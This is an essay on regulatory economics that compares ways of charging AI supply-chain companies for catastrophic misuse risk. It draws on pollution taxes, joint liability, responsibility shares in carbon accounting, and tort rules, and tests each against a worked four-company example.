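Fertiliser washes into rivers from many farms at once. A regulator can measure the pollution in the river, but not how much of it came from each farm. The economist Kathleen Segerson proposed a solution in 1988, which Segerson and Wu (2003), in *Nonpoint Pollution Control*, later built on. Every farm pays a tax on the total:

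$$T = \tau\,(x - \bar{x}),$$

where *x* is the pollution in the river, *x̄* is a cutoff that the regulator chooses, and *τ* is the cost to society of one more unit of pollution. If pollution falls below the cutoff, *T* is negative and every farm receives a subsidy. A farm that releases one unit less lowers its own bill by the full *τ*, whatever the other farms do. The regulator can move the cutoff to make farming more or less profitable without changing this incentive.

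Few governments have tried this. Millock and Salanié (2005), in *Nonpoint Source Pollution When Polluters Might Cooperate*, give Florida's Everglades Forever Act as a close example, because it automatically raises land taxes if total phosphorus pollution doesn't fall by a set amount. They also list three assumptions behind the economists' result, and all three are doubtful for AI companies. The regulator must be able to observe the total at least roughly, the polluters must make their decisions separately, and they must be risk-neutral, meaning that they mind a 1% chance of losing $100 as much as a certain loss of $1.

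Cooter and Porat (2004), in *Total Liability for Excessive Harm*, propose a version without the subsidy. Each participant pays for all the harm above the level that is best for society, and nobody pays if the total is at or below that level. In their example, two factories each put 150 units of pollution into a river and three others put in 100 each, for a total of 600. The regulator's target is 500. If the factories don't cut their pollution, each of the five pays for all 100 excess units, so the regulator collects five times the value of the excess harm.

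Suppose each unit does $1 of damage and the two dirtier factories can each cut 50 units for $25. Each factory would save $50 in damages by making the cut, so both do. Pollution falls to 500 and nobody pays any damages. If the five factories instead split the bill for all the pollution equally, a factory that cut 50 units would save only $10, so neither would spend the $25.

Cooter and Porat also apply the rule to supply chains. In one example, a company makes bottles, another fills them with soda, and a mistake by either can make a bottle explode. A consumer agency could estimate how many injuries would happen if both followed the best practices, and charge each company for all the injuries above that number. In another example, one hospital diagnoses skin cancer and sends its patients to a second hospital for treatment. If 20% of the patients die when 15% would have died with the best care,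 each hospital pays for all the extra deaths, so each has a reason to help the other improve.

The hospitals could also improve their figures by turning away patients who are likely to die. AI companies might similarly refuse customers in sensitive fields, such as biology laboratories, even when the benefits of serving them would outweigh the risk.

### The running example under a full charge

Suppose a regulator charges each of the four companies the whole expected harm every year. With no precautions, each pays $100 million. The deployer can cut its bill by $50 million for $5 million, so it acts. The cloud provider can then cut its bill by $25 million for $10 million, so it acts too. The developer would have to spend $20 million to save $12.5 million, and the chip maker $40 million to save the same amount, so neither acts. This combination has the lowest total cost to society, $40 million.

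It is also the only stable combination. In each of the other fifteen, at least one company could save money by adding or dropping a precaution. Under a full charge, any such change alters the company's own costs by exactly as much as society's. The regulator doesn't need to know what any of the precautions cost, because each company weighs the cost of its own precautions against the change in its charge.

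The companies would also have good reason to help each other. If the deployer were slow to act, the other three would each pay an extra $25 million a year. The developer might lend the deployer engineers, or at least answer its questions about how the model behaves.

The drawback is the size of the bill, in millions of dollars a year:

| Company | Precaution | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | 0 | 25 | 25 |
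| Cloud provider | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Developer | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Deployer | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| All four | 15 | 100 | 115 |

The regulator charges each of the four companies for the full $25 million of expected harm, so it collects $100 million. Charging a smaller fixed fraction of the harm would not give all four the same incentives as charging each the full amount.

Charging every company for the whole harm can still lead the wrong one to take a precaution when only one precaution is needed. In another of Dillbary's examples, a gas supplier could prevent a $100 accident at a restaurant with a $60 detector, or the restaurant's owner could prevent it with a $70 fire extinguisher. If they split the liability equally, neither will spend $60 or $70 to avoid paying $50. If each has to pay the full $100, each will act unless it expects the other to. They might end up with the extinguisher instead of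 the cheaper detector. If neither knows what the other has done, they might buy both, spending $130 to prevent $100 of harm. AI companies could easily duplicate precautions in this way, since a chip maker probably can't see what the deployer has done.

Dillbary also describes a case where diluted liability works better. Three campers would each have to spend $40 to keep their own campfire from burning down a $90 cabin, and one careless camper is enough to destroy it. Saving the cabin would take $120, which is more than it's worth. With an equal split, each careless camper expects to pay $30 and rightly doesn't spend the $40. Under a full charge, a camper who expected the others to be careful would spend $40 to avoid paying $90, and all three could keep doing this indefinitely. Theft of a model's weights may resemble the campfires, because a thief needs only one poorly guarded copy. The attack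 in the running example is different because every safeguard helps even if the others stay as they are.

### Charging only for excessive harm

Cooter and Porat's rule would reduce how much the regulator collects. In the running example, the best level of expected harm is $25 million. If each company pays only for expected harm above that level, the cloud provider and the deployer still take precautions, and nobody pays a charge. But the regulator would also need to know that $25 million is the best level, which depends on what all four companies' precautions cost.

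Removing the subsidy also creates two worse outcomes that are stable. Suppose the developer and the deployer act instead. The expected harm is $25 million, so nobody owes anything, but society's total cost is $50 million because the developer's precaution costs twice as much as the cloud provider's. The developer would lose money by stopping alone, since it would save $20 million but owe $25 million. The cloud provider has no reason to act too, because reducing the harm further would earn it nothing. The outcome where only the cloud provider and the developer act is stable in the same way, with a total cost of $55 million.

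Segerson's subsidy would prevent both. If the developer and the deployer were already acting, the cloud provider could spend $10 million to reduce the harm to $12.5 million and receive a $12.5 million subsidy. The developer would then save money by dropping its own precaution. That would leave the cloud provider and the deployer acting, which is the best combination. Cooter and Porat's proof doesn't cover the worse outcomes because it deals with small adjustments in care, while the precautions in the example are all or nothing.

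Segerson and Wu found related problems in a model of farmers who can avoid a future tax by meeting a water-quality target voluntarily. If the tax would apply only to pollution above the target, the farmers may all do nothing at first, since they can meet the target later and still pay no tax. A lower cutoff makes waiting less attractive, but makes some farmers more likely to leave the work to others. Both problems disappear if the regulator can apply a well-designed tax retroactively. An AI regulator that gave companies a few years to improve before charging them might face the same difficulty.

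### Companies that act together

The subsidy has its own drawback if the companies cooperate. Under a full charge, every $1 of expected harm costs the four companies $4 between them. The developer's precaution reduces the harm by $12.5 million, which saves the group $50 million, so the group pays $20 million for it. Society's total cost rises to $47.5 million. Segerson's tax has the same effect, except that the group receives $50 million in subsidies. Cooter and Porat call this a potentially fatal flaw in the subsidy. Under their own rule, the group gains nothing by reducing harm below $25 million, so it chooses the cheapest way to get there.

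| Rule | Society's total if the companies act separately | Society's total if they act as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Full charge | $40 million | $47.5 million |
| Charge above $25 million and subsidy below it | $40 million | $47.5 million |
| Charge above $25 million and no subsidy | $40, $50 or $55 million | $40 million |

Laboratory experiments support the prediction about cooperation. In *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters* (Suter, Vossler and colleagues, 2008), participants played polluters who each paid a tax on the group's total pollution. Their emissions came close to the best level for society when they couldn't communicate, but fell well below it when they could. Rescaling the tax could correct this.

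Millock and Salanié reach a similar conclusion in theory, since a cooperating group needs a much smaller tax. In the running example, charging each of the four companies a quarter of the harm would give a cooperating group the right incentive, because the charges would add up to the whole harm. But if the companies acted separately, only the deployer would act, and society's total would be $55 million. The regulator usually doesn't know whether the companies are cooperating. Millock and Salanié suggest letting polluters choose between a low tax on their total emissions and an ordinary tax on each polluter's own emissions, with inspections. Groups that cooperate will choose the low tax, and the others will choose the ordinary tax.

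Polluters do sometimes cooperate. Millock and Salanié describe an industrial estate in Gujarat, India, where an association of more than 400 chemical plants used fees and fines to make its members clean up. AI companies in the same supply chain already negotiate contracts, so a regulator probably shouldn't assume that they act separately. But if the charge is too high for a group, the result is too much safety, not too little. In the running example, this wastes $7.5 million a year, much less than the $60 million that society would lose if nobody acted.

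A company could also use the charge to threaten its partners. The deployer might demand a discount from the other three in return for keeping its precaution, since each would pay another $25 million if the deployer dropped it. Carrying out the threat would cost the deployer $20 million. Cooter and Porat think such threats will usually lack credibility for this reason, but admit that some might work.

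Mergers create another problem. If the cloud provider and the developer merged and the regulator charged the new company only once, their combined bill would fall from $50 million to $25 million without any improvement in safety. If the regulator kept charging once for each layer, the merged company would pay twice for the same harm and would buy the developer's precaution even though that precaution isn't worth its cost.

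### Companies that stay out of the market

Cooter and Porat reject charging everyone for the total harm because it would deter entry. If five factories each cause $100 of harm, each pays $500, so many worthwhile factories will never open and the number of participants will be, in their words, "far too low". The state could make up the difference by paying each factory a fixed subsidy of $400. Under Cooter and Porat's own rule, careful factories pay nothing for the harm they still cause, so slightly too many open. An entry tax of $100 would correct this.

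A supply chain differs from a row of factories because the product needs all four layers. Suppose the AI product in the running example is worth $60 million a year more than it costs to supply, before counting harm and precautions, and the four companies receive all of that value. Its harm and precautions cost society $40 million, so the product is worth having. Under a full charge, the companies would together pay $115 million and lose $55 million, so they would withdraw it. If they paid only for excessive harm, they would spend $15 million on precautions and keep $45 million. But under that rule they would also sell the product if it were worth only $30 million, which is less than it would cost society.

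A fixed refund or fee can correct both errors. The regulator could keep the full charge and refund a total of $75 million a year to the four companies, so that together they paid $25 million for $25 million of harm. Or it could charge only for excessive harm and collect $25 million in licence fees. Either way, it has to fix the amount in advance, because the companies would have less reason to reduce harm if refunds rose with it. How the companies divided the refund or fee would not affect their precautions, since none of them could change the amount by being more or less careful. Together they would pay only for the harm they caused, and each would still have the full incentive to reduce it.

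### A total that nobody can observe

Segerson's tax and Cooter and Porat's rule both suit a regulator that can measure the total harm but not each participant's part in it. A regulator of catastrophic AI risk can test each company's safeguard but can't measure the yearly probability of a catastrophe. Charging a company for only part of the risk still gives it too little incentive to act. But charging for the total no longer spares the regulator from inspecting individual companies, because it needs their failure rates to estimate the total. Cooter and Porat acknowledge that splitting liability may be the best rule when a regulator can verify everybody's precautions.

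Some errors in setting the target do little harm to incentives. Suppose the five factories have reached the ideal total of 500 units, but the regulator mistakenly sets the target at 400. Each factory wrongly pays for 100 units, but none can gain by cutting further on its own, because each cut would cost more than it saved. As a group, however, they could avoid all five payments by cutting to 400. A target that is too high does more damage, because the factories have no reason to reduce pollution below it.

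Errors in a risk estimate are more likely to be proportional than fixed, since the estimate multiplies several uncertain probabilities together. Cooter and Porat warn that proportional errors change incentives in ways that fixed errors don't. In the running example, suppose the regulator misjudges how likely an attempted attack is. The true initial expected harm is $100 million, and the right two companies act as long as the regulator's estimate is between $40 million and $160 million. If the estimate is lower, the cloud provider doesn't act, and if it is higher, the developer acts too.

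This range is narrow for an event that may never have happened. If the regulator estimated the original risk at 0.01 instead of 0.001, all four companies would act and society's total would be $81.25 million, but the companies would pay $250 million a year in charges for a true expected harm of $6.25 million. If each company were charged for a quarter of the risk instead, the same estimate would lead all but the chip maker to act, and the four would pay a total of $125 million for a true expected harm of $12.5 million. Because that is half of what they would pay under a full charge, they would have less reason to fight over the estimate.

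A regulator could avoid estimating the risk by waiting for an attack and then charging each company for the damage. Once the cloud provider and the deployer have acted, each company would face a 1 in 4,000 chance each year of a $100 billion bill. This averages $25 million a year, the same as the yearly charge, but few companies could pay the bill, and those that could might not consider the risk of it equivalent to a certain $25 million charge. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that Holmström's solution generally stops working when team members dislike risk. A yearly charge spares companies the risk of a huge bill, but they have to accept the regulator's estimate.

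### Full responsibility for the same act

Charging each of four companies for the whole harm can also seem unfair, because each appears to pay for what the others did. Cooter and Porat reply that companies which respond sensibly to their rule never pay, so the threat deters them without being carried out. They recognise that some moral traditions would condemn an excessive threat even if it worked perfectly. A careful company would also still have to pay if a careless partner pushed the harm above the target.

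Some philosophers reject the complaint's assumption that each event comes with a fixed amount of responsibility, so that one person's share shrinks when somebody else is also to blame. Suppose two people who don't know each other each put a lethal dose of poison into the same man's drink. Both are fully responsible for his death, because a person's responsibility depends on what that person did, knew and could control, and the other poisoner changes none of these.

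The running example is harder because no single failure is enough for the attack to succeed. It is closer to a case where two poisoners each add half of a lethal dose. Philosophers disagree about whether each is then fully responsible for the death. Some say no, because each contributed only part of what killed the victim. Others point out that even a full dose kills only if the victim drinks it and no doctor arrives in time, and they see no reason why it should matter that another person supplied the rest of what was needed. The first group replies that people ordinarily treat a second poisoner as a cause of the death and the absence of a doctor as background.

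The four companies can also argue that they only failed to stop an attack somebody else planned. But any one of them could have prevented it with a perfect safeguard, whereas neither of the poisoners who gave a full dose could have saved the victim by holding back. Responsibility also depends on how much each company could foresee. A deployer that ignored warnings about one of its users is probably more responsible than a chip maker that sold processors to a reputable cloud provider. The moral argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that the companies' shares of responsibility must add up to 100%, but a weaker reason to set every share at 100%.

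It also doesn't settle how much each company should pay. If an attack costs its victims $100 billion, that total stays the same however many companies are fully responsible for the attack.

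## The case for dividing the risk into shares that add up

If the four companies in the running example together create one risk of 0.001, their accounts should add up to 0.001. Equal shares would put 0.00025 in each account. A regulator could then add up every account in the industry and get a meaningful total without first working out which companies belong to the same supply chain.

The companies would also pay for the harm only once. If the cloud provider and the deployer took their precautions, the four companies would pay a total of $25 million in charges and $15 million for the precautions. This $40 million equals the product's cost to society, so the companies would keep selling it if it were worth $60 million a year and withdraw it if it were worth $30 million. A full charge gives this result only if the regulator also pays the right refund, and a charge for excessive harm does so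 only if the regulator also collects the right licence fee.

Dividing the risk also allows a larger share for a company that contributed more. Under a full charge, a small deployer gets the same $25 million bill as a chip maker many times its size. Setting shares by contribution requires people to agree on how to measure it, and carbon accountants, banks and courts each measure it differently.

### Shares by value added

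Gallego and Lenzen (2005), in *A consistent input-output formulation of shared producer and consumer responsibility*, divided responsibility for pollution among everyone in a supply chain, into shares that add up to the whole without overlapping. Their formulas didn't specify how large each share should be. Lenzen, Murray and colleagues (2007), in *Shared producer and consumer responsibility*, proposed an answer while a committee was drafting standards for ecological footprints, which measure the land needed to supply a product. The draft standards aimed to assess producers as well as consumers, cover each product's whole life cycle and avoid double counting. Lenzen and colleagues argued that, strictly speaking, only two of these aims can be met at once, and that sharing responsibility comes closest to meeting all three.

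Their example is food sold in a glass jar. The figures are in hectares:

| Stage | Own footprint | Counting all earlier stages | Half passed on at each sale | Split by value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sand mine | 8.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Glass maker | 0.4 | 8.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Jar maker | 0.2 | 8.6 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| Food manufacturer | 0.2 | 8.8 | 0.7 | 0.74 |
| Consumer | 0 | 8.8 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
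| Total | 8.8 | 42.6 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

If everyone counts all the earlier stages, the accounts add up to almost five times the real footprint. Passing on half at each sale corrects the total, but companies can then change the shares by adding a sale, even if nothing physical changes. Suppose the food manufacturer sells through an agent who adds nothing to the product. The agent keeps half of the last 0.7 hectares, and the consumer's share falls from 0.7 to 0.35.

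Lenzen and colleagues remove this loophole by using value added, which is the difference between a company's sales and what it pays other companies for supplies. The fraction of the footprint that company *i* keeps is

$$1-\alpha_i = \frac{v_i}{x_i - T_{ii}},$$

where *v<sub>i</sub>* is its value added and the denominator is its sales, leaving out trade within its own industry. The jar maker sells $8 million of jars and adds $4.8 million of that value itself, so it keeps 60% of the 2.4 hectares that reach it, or 1.44. An agent who adds no value keeps nothing. A real company can't shrink the consumer's share by splitting itself up either. The glass maker buys sand for $1.6 million and sells glass for $3.2 million, so it passes on half. If it became two companies, with the first selling to the second for $2.4 million, the first would pass on two-thirds and the second three-quarters of that,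 which is still half.

The moral argument for this rule is that value added roughly indicates control. A company that transforms its inputs probably has more say over how the product is made than one that resells them. But value added includes profit. A chip maker with few competitors can charge high prices, which would raise its share of an AI risk without giving it more control over an attack. A developer that published its model's weights for free would earn nothing from them, so its share would be zero.

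The method also passes responsibility from sellers to buyers. In the running example, the attack happens at the deployer, the last company in the chain, so the other three would carry no responsibility. *Distance-based shared responsibility*, by Temurshoev and Miller, mentions a later version that passes responsibility from buyers to sellers and sets the shares by sales to final buyers. If each company kept a share of responsibility equal to the fraction of its output that it sold to final buyers, a deployer that sold only to the public would again keep all of it.

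A regulator could avoid this problem by giving each layer a share of the risk equal to its share of the product's total value added. If the chip maker and the deployer each add 30% of the value, the developer 25% and the cloud provider 15%, those percentages would be their shares of the 0.001.

Researchers still disagree about the best basis for the shares. Temurshoev and Miller propose replacing value added with a measure of how far an industry is from its primary inputs, such as labour. *Reconciling Producer and Consumer Responsibilities*, by Chen, Xu and Gao, proposes a model that needs no such parameter. Each of these rules can produce shares that add up, so we can't use that test to decide which one is right.

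### Shares in bank accounts

Banks use split shares to report the emissions of the companies they finance. The Partnership for Carbon Accounting Financials (PCAF), an industry-led group, writes the rules. Under PCAF's *Financed Emissions* (2025), a bank reports

$$\frac{\text{amount it has lent or invested}}{\text{total value of the company}} \times \text{the company's emissions}.$$

If a bank has lent $20 million to a power station worth $200 million, it reports 100 of the station's 1,000 tonnes of emissions. The station's value includes its shares and its debts, so the portions of all its lenders and shareholders add up to 100%. A listed company's value depends on its share price. If a rise in the share price took the station's value to $250 million, the bank's portion would fall to 80 tonnes, even though the station burned as much gas as before.

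The portions add up only within one company. A bank that also finances the station's customers can still record the same tonnes more than once. PCAF accepts that this kind of double counting is unavoidable and requires banks to report scope 3 separately to make it visible. Under an AI rule, each company's shareholders could likewise divide its recorded risk exactly, while each of the four companies still recorded the full 0.001.

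Banks also help companies sell new shares and bonds, usually without investing their own money. PCAF's *Facilitated Emissions Standard* (2023) multiplies the bank's portion by a further 33%. A bank that arranged the sale of $50 million of the power station's bonds would report

$$\frac{50}{200} \times 0.33 \times 1{,}000 = 82.5 \text{ tonnes}.$$

The bank reports its 82.5 tonnes only in the year of the sale, whereas the investors report their emissions every year they hold the bonds. The investors already report all 250 tonnes in that first year, so the bank's 82.5 tonnes are counted twice. For this reason, PCAF forbids banks from adding these emissions to those of the companies they finance directly. The 33% is a discount for the bank's smaller role, not one of a set of shares that add up to one.

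The one-third figure has little to do with emissions. A summary of the standard, PCAF's *Facilitated Emissions* (2023), traces it to the Basel Committee's rules on how important a bank's activities are to the financial system. According to Business Recorder's *Banks get carbon emissions standard they sought for stock, bond deals*, banks working on the standard had voted to exclude the other two-thirds. The campaign group ShareAction was disappointed with the result, although banks may also publish the full figure. PCAF's director said finding the number was complex and the main aim was a method all banks could use. AI companies negotiating their own shares would have a similar interest in low numbers. An agreed number might make their accounts comparable, but it would be weak evidence of what each company had contributed.

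### Shares by fault and by intent

Courts have long experience of dividing a harm among several parties. Guttel and Leshem (2014), in *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability*, explain that American courts look at how risky each party's conduct was and how strongly it was connected to the harm. They simplify this to a rule under which each party's share is proportional to the probability that its own part fails:

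$$s_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}.$$

In the running example, the four failure rates happen to add up to one, so each company's failure rate is also its share of the risk. The chip maker carries 50%, the cloud provider and the deployer 20% each, and the developer 10%. A company that improves its safeguard now gains in two ways, because the total harm falls and so does its own share of it.

Guttel and Leshem show that this double reward can still be too small. In their example, two manufacturers each make a component for the same product. Each component has a 2/3 chance of being defective, or 1/3 if its maker spends $16 on care. Customers lose $90 if both components are defective, so the expected harm is $40 if neither maker takes care, $20 if one does and $10 if both do. The total cost is lowest, at $36, when only one takes care. But if neither takes care, each pays $20. A maker who took care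 alone would pay the $16 plus a third of the remaining $20 in harm, or about $22.67, so neither does and the total stays at $40.

The result reverses if a single defective component is enough to cause the harm. Suppose the expected harm is $80 if neither maker takes care, $70 if one does and $50 if both do. Care costs each maker $16, which is more than it saves overall. But a maker who takes care alone cuts its share of the harm from half of $80 to a third of $70, saving $16.67. Both therefore take care, partly to shift the harm onto each other's share, and the total cost rises from $80 to $82. AI companies guarding copies of the same model's weights might overspend in this way.

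The attack in the running example requires every safeguard to fail, so the danger is that companies take too little care. Once the deployer has acted, the cloud provider pays about $11.1 million a year under this rule. Halving its failure rate would cut that to $3.1 million, saving $8 million, but the precaution costs $10 million, so the provider doesn't take it.

Guttel and Leshem also let one maker choose first. In some cases, that maker skips its precaution because it knows the second will then find it worthwhile to act. Chip makers and developers often make their decisions before deployers do, so they might similarly leave precautions to deployers.

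*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) proposes dividing liability for AI by how far each party's intent shaped the harmful output. It describes five stages: choosing what the system optimises for, training it, deploying it, using it and watching for harm afterwards. At each stage, a court would consider whether the party made a deliberate choice, whether that choice contributed to a foreseeable harm, and how large the party's share should be. The more specific a party's intent was to the output, the larger its share. In one example, a chatbot fails to react when a user writes about a school shooting and then searches for a map of a school and nearby gun shops. Responsibility shifts from the developer of the underlying model to the company that designed the chatbot without adequate safeguards or memory between messages.

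This approach suits cases where one company made an identifiable bad decision. It gives less guidance about chip makers, whom Hilbert doesn't list as separate actors. It could also assign most of the responsibility for a deliberate attack to the attacker, whose intent was the most specific, although Hilbert would still hold companies liable for inadequate safeguards. Suppose the attacker were assigned 70% of the responsibility and the four companies 7.5% each. The deployer would then save only $3.75 million by taking a precaution that costs it $5 million. No company would act, and society would lose $100 million a year. A regulator can't collect a yearly charge from an attacker who hasn't attacked yet, so it would have to divide the attacker's share among the companies if it wanted the shares to cover the whole harm.

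Hilbert recognises that each company's share is hard to prove when several companies build one system. One model is the American law on cleaning up toxic waste, under which each contributor is liable for its share and must produce evidence if it disputes that share. Where nobody can separate the contributions, Hilbert would use joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any of the responsible parties. The running example appears to be a case where the contributions can't be separated.

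### Whether a joint risk has natural shares

If four power stations emit 250 tonnes each, their shares of the 1,000-tonne total are a matter of fact. A risk that depends on several failures at once has no such natural shares, a difficulty that scientists in other fields have also met.

In epidemiology, the attributable fraction is the proportion of cases of a disease that would not have occurred without a particular exposure. Suppose that 50 in every 1,000 asbestos workers who smoke get lung cancer. If they hadn't smoked, 5 would have got it, and if they hadn't worked with asbestos, 10 would have. The attributable fraction is then 90% for smoking and 80% for asbestos, which adds up to 170%. Both figures are correct, because many of the cases needed both exposures and so count towards both fractions. A health department can use the 90% to judge a campaign against smoking, but it can't treat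 the two fractions as shares of a single total.

Engineers get similar results when they study nuclear reactors. They list the combinations of failures that could damage the reactor's core and estimate the probability of each. Fussell-Vesely importance, a common measure of a component's importance, is roughly the fraction of the total risk that comes from combinations including that component's failure. If a pump and its backup must both fail, that combination counts toward the importance of each. The running example has only one combination, in which all four safeguards fail, so each safeguard has an importance of one and the four importances add up to four.

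Contributions can also add up to less than the harm. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) gives an example in which two firms pollute a river. Either firm's pollution alone would kill 70 fish, and together they kill 100. Each firm can therefore say that its carelessness killed only 30 more fish, which leaves 40 of the dead fish unaccounted for. In another of the paper's examples, the contributions add up to more than the harm. The damage is the square of total emissions, and the firms emit 15 and 25 units when the law allows each of them 10. Their excess emissions raise the damage from 400 to 1,600, an increase of 1,200. The damage would have been 375 lower if only the first firm had obeyed the law, and 975 lower if only the second had, which adds up to 1,350.

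*CENTRY*, a method for monitoring AI risk, divides a budget among datasets, hardware and models. Banerjee and Raju, who developed it, call this division "operational". They don't claim that the three components act independently or that an observer could work out each one's true contribution from the system's behaviour. When the components interact, the rating procedure determines how much of the resulting risk to record under each.

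Such a division can still be useful inside one organisation. Under *CENTRY*, each component has its own risk limit and also counts towards the total. Suppose the limits are 0.0003 for datasets, 0.0003 for hardware and 0.0004 for models. If the estimated risks are 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0005, the total of 0.0007 is within the budget of 0.001, but the model exceeds its limit, so the operator should change it. Within one organisation, a slightly wrong division does not make one team pay for another, but between companies with different shareholders the same arbitrary choice would decide who pays.

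*CENTRY*'s three components also leave out deployment, where the attack in the running example takes place. Banerjee and Raju note that others could add it, along with extra terms for interactions. But in that example, the whole risk comes from the interaction. If any three of the four safeguards were perfect, no attack would succeed even if the fourth failed every time, so the separate terms would all be zero and the interaction term would be 0.001.

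Several plausible measures can divide that 0.001 into percentage shares, but they give very different percentages. The last measure in the table below starts from how much the risk would rise if one company had no safeguard. It would rise by 0.001 without the chip maker's safeguard, by 0.004 without either the cloud provider's or the deployer's, and by 0.009 without the developer's. Each company's share is its increase divided by the sum of all four.

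| Basis for the shares | Chip maker | Cloud provider | Developer | Deployer | Society's yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | $55 million |
| Value added | 30% | 15% | 25% | 30% | $55 million |
| Failure rate | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% | $55 million |
| Increase in risk without the safeguard | 6% | 22% | 50% | 22% | $100 million |

The chip maker carries half the risk if the shares depend on failure rates, and almost none if they depend on how much the risk would rise without each safeguard. The developer's share is small under the first method and large under the second, because its safeguard is the best of the four and losing it would matter most. The Shapley value, which averages a company's contribution over every combination of the others, happens to give each company a quarter here.

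The final column assumes that the companies act separately and that the regulator recalculates the shares whenever a safeguard changes. Under the first three rules, only the deployer improves its safeguard. Under the last rule, no company does, because improving a safeguard increases that company's share. If the deployer halved its failure rate, its share would rise from 22% to 39%, and its total cost, including the precaution, would rise from $22.2 million to $24.6 million.

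### Choosing shares for their incentives

Since the risk has no natural shares, a regulator could choose them for their effect on behaviour. Equal quarters would do badly because the cloud provider would save only $6.25 million by spending $10 million. Only the deployer would act, and the total cost to society would be $55 million instead of $40 million.

Now suppose the regulator assigns 0.4 of the risk to the deployer and 0.6 to the cloud provider. The deployer saves at least $10 million by acting, whatever the cloud provider does. Once the deployer has acted, acting saves the cloud provider $15 million and costs it $10 million, so it acts too. Society's total falls to $40 million, the lowest possible, and the shares still add up to one. The deployer pays $15 million in total, the cloud provider $25 million and the others nothing.

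These exact numbers aren't essential. The deployer needs a share above 0.2, because its $5 million precaution removes $25 million of harm once the cloud provider has acted. By the same reasoning, the cloud provider needs a share above 0.4. Together they need only a little more than 0.6, and the regulator can distribute the rest as it likes. In general, if company *i*'s precaution costs *c<sub>i</sub>* and removes *b<sub>i</sub>* of harm when the other worthwhile precautions are already in place, suitable shares exist as long as

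$$\sum_i \frac{c_i}{b_i} < 1,$$

where the sum includes only the companies that ought to act.

This method requires the regulator to know every company's costs, and the companies have good reason to mislead it. Under these shares, the cloud provider pays $25 million a year and the developer pays nothing. The provider would be better off convincing the regulator that screening customers was too expensive and that the developer should carry the 0.6 share instead. The developer still wouldn't act, because its precaution costs $20 million and its share of the saving would be only $15 million. Society's total cost would go back up to $55 million. The shares also no longer track contribution in any ordinary sense, since the chip maker pays nothing even though its safeguard fails half the time.

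Sometimes no suitable shares exist. Suppose the deployer's precaution cost $8 million and the cloud provider's $18 million. Both would be worth buying, because society's total cost would be $51 million with both and $58 million with only the deployer's. But the deployer would need a share of at least 0.32 and the cloud provider at least 0.72, and those shares add up to 1.04, which is more than 1.

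This problem gets worse when companies can choose how careful to be. Return to the original costs, and suppose the deployer can halve its failure rate a second time for another $8 million. The best outcome is now for the deployer to take both steps and the cloud provider to take its one, which reduces expected harm to $12.5 million and society's total to $35.5 million. However, each company's last step removes only $12.5 million of harm. The deployer therefore needs a share of at least 0.64 to take its $8 million step, and the cloud provider needs at least 0.8 to take its $10 million one, which add up to 1.44. With shares of 0.4 and 0.6, the companies would settle on a total of $38 million if the deployer took its second step, or $40 million if the cloud provider acted instead.

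The split of 0.4 and 0.6 worked before because both precautions had benefits far above their costs, so a company could ignore most of the benefit and still find the precaution worthwhile. But the more finely a company can adjust its care, the closer the benefit of its last worthwhile step comes to the cost. Holmström's argument about teams then applies, and only a company with a share of one would continue to the best level of care. If two or more companies can adjust their care in this way, no fixed set of shares that adds up to one can give them all the right incentive.

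Most real safeguards are adjustable. A cloud provider can screen more customers or investigate them more thoroughly, and a developer can spend another month testing its model. Large one-off decisions, such as whether to check customers' identities at all, are more like the bargains that split shares can handle.

### Contracts, standards and monitoring

Defenders of split shares can reply that a charge isn't the only influence on how companies behave, and that the companies might correct the incentives themselves by contract. Guttel and Leshem's results depend on the assumption that the manufacturers can't contract over how careful to be, or that doing so would cost too much. AI companies already have contracts with their suppliers and customers.

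If the risk is split into equal quarters, only the deployer acts. If the cloud provider acted too, it would lose $3.75 million, but the other three companies would save $6.25 million each. They could each pay it $1.5 million a year to screen its customers, which would leave the cloud provider with a gain of $0.75 million and the others with $4.75 million each. If the chip maker refused to pay, the developer and the deployer could pay $2 million each and still gain. The group also wouldn't buy precautions that aren't worth their cost, which it would do under a full charge.

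Such a deal is harder to arrange with more companies and longer chains. A cloud provider may serve thousands of deployers, most of whom would prefer that someone else pay for the screening. Those who did pay would also have to check that the screening was effective. As Cobbe and colleagues explained, companies often know little about others several steps away in the chain. Contracts are therefore most likely to help between direct partners, such as a developer and the cloud provider that hosts its model.

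Required standards of care are a more general solution. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it was less careful than the law requires. Guttel and Leshem give an example in which two companies take care regardless of how the law divides liability between them. Each should spend $20 to help prevent a harm of $100, and if both are careless, A pays 90% and B pays 10%. A would rather spend $20 than pay $90, so it takes care. B would then be the only careless party and have to pay the full $100, so it takes care too.

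Lando and Schweizer prove a broader version for any number of companies. If the careless companies' payments always cover at least the extra harm caused by carelessness, and the standards are set at the best level, the companies can't get stuck in an inefficient outcome. They can get stuck if the payments are too low. Suppose each of the river's two polluters could prevent its pollution for $49, and each fish is worth $1. It would be best for both to do so, because spending $98 would save 100 fish. But if the law charged each firm only for the 30 fish that its own care would have saved, both might keep polluting rather than spend $49.

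In the running example, a regulator could require the cloud provider and the deployer to halve their failure rates. If only the cloud provider disobeyed, it would pay for the extra $25 million of harm, so it would rather spend the $10 million to comply. The regulator could then divide the remaining $25 million of expected harm among all four companies in any proportions it considered fair. This combination of standards and shares is probably the strongest argument for splitting the risk. The standards determine the precautions, while the shares keep the total accurate and make the companies pay for the remaining harm. The companies would pay $40 million in all, so they would still withdraw a product worth only $30 million.

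However, the regulator still needs to know which precautions are worthwhile, as it did when it chose shares of 0.4 and 0.6. A company that has met its standard has little reason to adopt a better safeguard if it discovers one. Someone also has to detect violations, and Hilbert notes that proving what a developer should have done differently can require access to its systems and considerable expertise. The usual remedy is to presume that a system was defective if it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and to let the company show that it took adequate care.

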